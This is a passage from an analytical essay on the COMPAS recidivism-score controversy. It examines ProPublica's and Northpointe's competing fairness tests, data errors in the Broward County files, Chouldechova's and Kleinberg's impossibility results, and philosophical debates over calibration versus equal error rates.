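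Responsibly's *Demo*, the documentation of a software package for fairness testing, allows a rougher comparison for COMPAS because it lists how many Black and white defendants received each score from 1 to 10. From those counts, a randomly chosen Black defendant outscored a randomly chosen white defendant 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Within each race, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested outscored one who was not 69 per cent of the time, a measure known as the AUC. COMPAS therefore separated Black from white defendants almost as well as it separated people who were rearrested from people who were not. This shows how closely scores were associated with race in Broward County, which the forward regressions do not reveal. It does not prove that the score was a stand-in for race, because its legitimate inputs, such as prior offences, may also differ by race.

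### Samples and records

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had used several samples that gave different results. ProPublica used 7,214 people for its tables of counts and 6,172 for its general-score regression. The second sample was smaller because the regression needed details of the original charge, and ProPublica dropped people whose charge or arrest date was more than thirty days from their assessment. The Cox model, which does not need a full two years of follow-up for everyone, covered 10,314 people.

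ProPublica agreed that the score looked less accurate in the Cox sample but said it had used the most complete data each method allowed. The explanation is reasonable, and the choice between the two smaller samples makes little difference to the dispute. By Responsibly's figures, the false positive rates in the regression sample were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants, compared with 45 and 23 per cent in the larger of the two. The positive predictive values were 65 and 59 per cent, compared with 63 and 59 per cent.

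Northpointe also found overlapping time intervals in the Cox data, where a person's second period out of custody began before the first had ended. ProPublica admitted the error, which affected four of the 10,985 defendants in its analysis of the violent score, and said that removing them would not change the results.

Northpointe had less basis for its complaint that it was unclear whether the people in the sample were awaiting trial when the county scored them. ProPublica replied that the county's data recorded each person's legal status and that it had kept only pretrial assessments. Flores and colleagues objected, with more reason, that Northpointe had developed the two recidivism scores for people under supervision after their cases had ended. Tools for pretrial use usually predict other outcomes, such as missing a court date, which ProPublica did not count. But Broward County gave these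 scores to judges at pretrial hearings, so ProPublica tested the tool as the county used it, and the objection applies as much to the county as to ProPublica.

### The error in the two-year file

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the 7,214 people by assessment date and found the most serious mistake in the data. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. The file nevertheless contained 998 such people, all of whom had been rearrested.

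ProPublica kept people in its data if it could observe them for two years or if they had a new arrest within that time. Among people assessed after the cutoff, this rule kept only those with a new arrest. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the study independently of his job, knew of no earlier paper that had pointed out the problem, although many researchers had used the file.

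The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and the overall share of correct labels also hardly moved, while the predictive values changed substantially. The effect on each race depends on how the 998 people were distributed. If the correction removed the same share of rearrested people from every cell of the tables, the results would be:

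| | Black, as published | White, as published | Black, adjusted | White, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 42% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 54% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% | 73% | 78% |

On this assumption, the mistake does not undermine either side's main argument. The gaps in the error rates are unchanged, and the predictive values still differ by only about four or five points. The Cox model did not use the two-year file, so the mistake does not affect the result that Black defendants had the higher hazard at every risk label.

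The correction makes COMPAS look worse at identifying people who will be rearrested. ProPublica reported that 61 per cent of the people whom the score marked as higher risk were arrested again within two years, which Angwin and colleagues described as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". This figure, the positive predictive value, falls to about 52 per cent after the correction.

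## Which error rates should count as fairness

In Broward County, predictive values were similar for Black and white defendants but error rates differed, and this pattern held after the regressions and the corrections to the data. In late 2016 several groups of researchers proved that an imperfect score cannot equalise both predictive values and error rates when groups have different base rates. Someone has to choose which rates to equalise, and the proofs do not show which choice is right.

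### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the disputed rates in one equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who are rearrested, the higher-risk label catches a share equal to 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR), so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

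FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit the equation, as any such table must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p ÷ (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 45% | 23% |

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ. Suppose that COMPAS had a PPV of 0.62 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. The false positive rates would still be 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of the actual 21. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 26 per cent at the same PPV would raise their false negative rate to 60 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for white defendants.

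Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that have not been divided into two labels. They used a strict form of calibration, which requires the rearrest rate at every score to match the predicted risk in each group. For example, 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk must be rearrested. Their two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people who are rearrested, and the same average score among people who are not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

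Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of people who are not rearrested and y is the average score of those who are, then p = (1 − p)x + py, which gives p = x ÷ (1 + x − y). Groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction (x = 0 and y = 1), where the first equation holds for any p.

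COMPAS scores are deciles, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But the mean scores Hamilton calculated fail both balance conditions, because Black defendants had higher averages whatever the outcome.

### ProPublica's report on the proofs

In December 2016 ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* described work by four groups of scholars who had independently reached the same conclusion. The article presented their results as support for ProPublica's original charge, saying that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". But the proofs show only that predictive values and error rates cannot both be equal when base rates differ. They do not settle which inequality should count as bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016), one of the four groups, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the disagreement came down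 to "a subtle ethical question".

The article also reported a possible remedy from Chouldechova, who had changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. Her equation relating error rates to predictive value gives almost the same result.

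That rise does not mean the score became better at forecasting. With white defendants' error rates, Black defendants in ProPublica's data would have about 380 fewer false positives and about 375 more false negatives. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but different people would be misclassified.

The remedy also requires a different cut point for each race. Chouldechova told ProPublica that to get equal outcomes, "you would have to treat people differently." *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review article, proposes equal error rates for sentencing algorithms and takes affirmative action in higher education as its model. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so that model now offers less legal support.

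In one of the four papers, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined nondiscrimination as equal error rates. Srebro told ProPublica that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. ProPublica compared the problem to screening for breast cancer but again confused two of the rates, using "positive predictive value" for a test's ability to find most cancers, which is the true positive rate.

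### The practitioner and the defendant

Northpointe preferred predictive values because a judge knows a defendant's label but not the outcome. That is a good reason to tell judges the predictive values, but not to ignore error rates when a county reviews the tool, because by then the county can look up the outcomes and count who received the wrong label. The company's own 2017 guide used error rates this way for a California county.

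Northpointe also argued that unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Chouldechova's identity supports this. The gap in false positive rates therefore does not prove that the score is faulty, although an accurate score can still do harm that a court should avoid.

ProPublica argued from the defendants' point of view, which the statistician Andrew Gelman supported in comments to its reporters. Danielle Citron, a law professor, connected the errors to due process, which she said exists "to prevent people from being falsely accused". The comparison is imperfect because giving someone a risk label does not accuse them of a crime. If 63 per cent of people with a label are rearrested, the fact that the other 37 per cent are not does not show that the forecast was mistaken. But a defendant who stays in jail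 because of the label loses the same freedom whether or not the forecast was mistaken.

Chouldechova calculated this harm for a simple policy that gives everyone labelled higher risk the same extra penalty. Among people who are not rearrested, the racial gap in average penalty equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants in this group would spend an average of 6.4 more days there than white defendants. Judges in Broward County could disregard the score, so the real gap is unknown.

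The same calculation gives the opposite result when a high score brings help. Chouldechova gives the example of the federal courts' risk tool, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk. There, a false positive might give someone a service he did not need, while a false negative would keep someone from getting a service he needed. How much each error rate matters therefore depends on what officials do with the label.

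### The argument from 59 and 51 per cent

ProPublica also compared the share of each group labelled higher risk with the share who were rearrested. COMPAS labelled 59 per cent of Black defendants higher risk, and 51 per cent were rearrested. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS labelled too many Black defendants higher risk and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Hamilton made the same comparison in her sample and called the result a failure of calibration.

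The comparison depends heavily on the cut point. The excess of higher-risk labels over rearrests equals false positives minus false negatives, and raising the cut point reduces false positives and increases false negatives. In Northpointe's tables, a cut point of 6 labels 49 per cent of Black defendants higher risk, which removes the excess without changing anyone's score. At a cut point of 8, the share labelled higher risk falls far below the rearrest rate in both groups, so by ProPublica's reasoning the same scores would underestimate the risk of both groups.

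A higher-risk label does not predict that everyone who has it will be rearrested. A court that considers a missed rearrest (a false negative) worse than a false alarm (a false positive) has reason to label more people higher-risk than will be rearrested. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive.

A better version of the argument compares the gap between groups in the share labelled higher risk with the gap in their base rates. The labelled shares differ by 24 percentage points, while the base rates differ by 12. In Hamilton's sample, the labelled shares still differ by 16 points at a cut point of 8, while the base rates differ by 13. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022 that a fair score must satisfy "base rate tracking", meaning average scores should differ between groups by as much as the base rates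 do. *Reevaluating COMPAS* discusses this criterion in relation to the Broward dispute.

Base rate tracking suits scores that are probabilities. When it is applied to labels, even scores that are exactly right can fail it, because sorting people into two labels can exaggerate a modest difference in risk. In the made-up example of Groups A and B, the base rates differed by only 6 points, but the shares with high scores differed by 20.

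### The case for calibration

The philosopher Brian Hedden defended calibration in 2021 with an imaginary case, which *People are not coins* (2022) describes and disputes. Each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor assigns each person the marked chance as a score, which seems perfectly fair. The people are then divided between two rooms with the same average chance of heads. The chances are near 0 or 1 in one room and nearer one half in the other.

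Suppose that half the coins in Room A have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half a 10 per cent chance, while in Room B the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. If the predictor labels everyone above 50 per cent a likely "heads person", the expected rates are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

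Hedden tested eleven criteria of fairness on his own version, and only calibration held. He concluded that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves, especially because it does not rely on different base rates. But it gives Northpointe only partial support, because predictive parity fails too. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut point. Hedden's argument fits Northpointe's comparison of two broad labels less well than it fits the tests by Flores and colleagues, who compared rearrest among people with the same score.

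*People are not coins* replies that predictions about people differ morally from readings of a coin. The mark on a coin describes only that coin, whereas COMPAS infers a defendant's risk from other people's records. Its designers decide which facts make people similar enough to compare. Those decisions can treat a group unfairly, and the coin example leaves them out.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the common view that a calibrated score "means the same thing" in every group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score may match rearrest rates in some of them but not others. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, found that women received COMPAS scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk. A given score could therefore indicate nearly the same risk for Black and white defendants but a lower risk for women than for men. When Downey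 used separate cut points to equalise the predictive values for women and men, the gap between their error rates widened.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a more practical argument for calibration. If people with the same score have different rearrest rates depending on race, a judge who cares only about rearrest has an incentive to treat them differently by race. The paper treats this problem as a matter of degree, measured by the difference between groups' outcomes at each score. Flores and colleagues reported rearrest rates for each label in Broward County, and Black defendants' rates were higher every time, by at most 6 percentage points. The incentive would therefore have been small and would have favoured white defendants.

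Calibration alone cannot rule out discrimination. A score that gave every Black defendant a 51 per cent risk, the group's base rate, regardless of individual differences, would be calibrated for that group. But with a cut point of 50 per cent, it would label all of them higher risk, including the 1,795 who were not rearrested. The resulting false positive rate of 100 per cent would be the first sign of something wrong.

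### The case for error rates

In "Measuring Algorithmic Fairness" (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued for using error rates to assess fairness. She reasoned that predictive values concern what an official should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how officials act. She gave most weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision rule trades one kind of mistake for the other. In Broward County that ratio was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Hellman treated such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness and look for its source, not as unfair in itself.

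That modest claim is easier to defend than a requirement of equal rates, because the ratio can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same rule. In the made-up example, the ratio was 2 in Group A and 0.9 in Group B, although the scores were exactly right and both groups had the same cut point.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explained in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) why a group's error rates shift with the spread of risk in the group, even if the score and the rule stay the same. A cut point decides what happens to people whose risk is close to it, but the error rates also depend on everyone far above or below it.

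Their point implies that COMPAS would have become fairer by ProPublica's test if police in Broward County had simply arrested more low-risk Black people. If police had arrested another 1,000 Black people whom COMPAS labelled low risk, and 35 per cent of them were later rearrested, the same rate as for the Black defendants already given that label, the Black false positive rate would fall from 45 to 33 per cent and the false negative rate would rise from 28 to 39 per cent. Both would move closer to the white rates, while the predictive values would stay the same.

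### Rearrest as a measure of crime

Both sides' tests take rearrest as the outcome, so biased arrest data could undermine them. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the white defendants with no new arrest had committed a crime without being caught, and that no Black defendants had. The white rate of reoffending would then be 51 per cent, the same as the Black rate. Among people labelled higher risk, 67 per cent of white defendants would have reoffended, against 63 per cent of Black defendants. Among those labelled low risk, the figures would be 43 and 35 per cent. COMPAS would have overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants with the same label, and Northpointe's main evidence would not have shown this.

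The white false positive rate would stay at 23 per cent in this example only because the hidden crimes were spread evenly across the labels. If more of them were among people labelled higher risk, the rate would fall. False arrests would also distort the error rates. A Black defendant who was labelled higher risk and then arrested for something he had not done would count as a correct prediction, so the actual false positive rate for Black defendants could be higher than 45 per cent.

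The bias could also run in the opposite direction, if police solved fewer of the crimes that Black defendants committed. According to *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, a set of course notes, Fogliato and colleagues found in 2021 that racial bias in arrests, relative to actual offences, varies from place to place. A national figure would therefore not show whether, or in which direction, arrests in Broward County were biased, and the court records that ProPublica collected contain no independent count of crimes.

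### Attempts to reconcile the tests

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the conflict by changing what the tests compare. In a 2023 article on reconciling fairness criteria, Fabian Beigang proposed matching members of each group on relevant characteristics before comparing them. If the matched groups have the same base rate, Chouldechova's identity no longer requires their error rates to differ. Deciding which characteristics are relevant is difficult. Researchers who match on prior arrests, for example, assume that those arrests fairly reflect past conduct, which is part of what ProPublica and its critics disagreed about.

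*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) abandons the search for a universal test of fairness. It equates fairness with the absence of discrimination and argues that violating calibration may be unfair in one setting and acceptable in another. An example in which fairness clearly requires calibration, or equal error rates, therefore does not establish a general rule. This seems right for COMPAS, since the harm from an error depends on whether the label leads to jail, supervision or help. A county would then have to justify its choice of test by how it uses the score.

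Other critics consider the comparison too narrow. Hamilton reports that more than 100 legal, watchdog and civil rights organisations signed a statement of concern about pretrial risk assessment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2022 lecture that people mostly use quantitative tests of discrimination to justify the status quo. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), he, Angelina Wang and others questioned deciding how to treat people by predicting their futures, partly because an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision. Comparing error rates in Broward County assumes that a forecast of rearrest should affect who is released before trial. Even a score that passed every test in this dispute could be a bad reason to jail someone who would have returned to court after a text message. But as long as a county uses such a score, counting its errors by race is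 one of the few ways to find out whom they affect.
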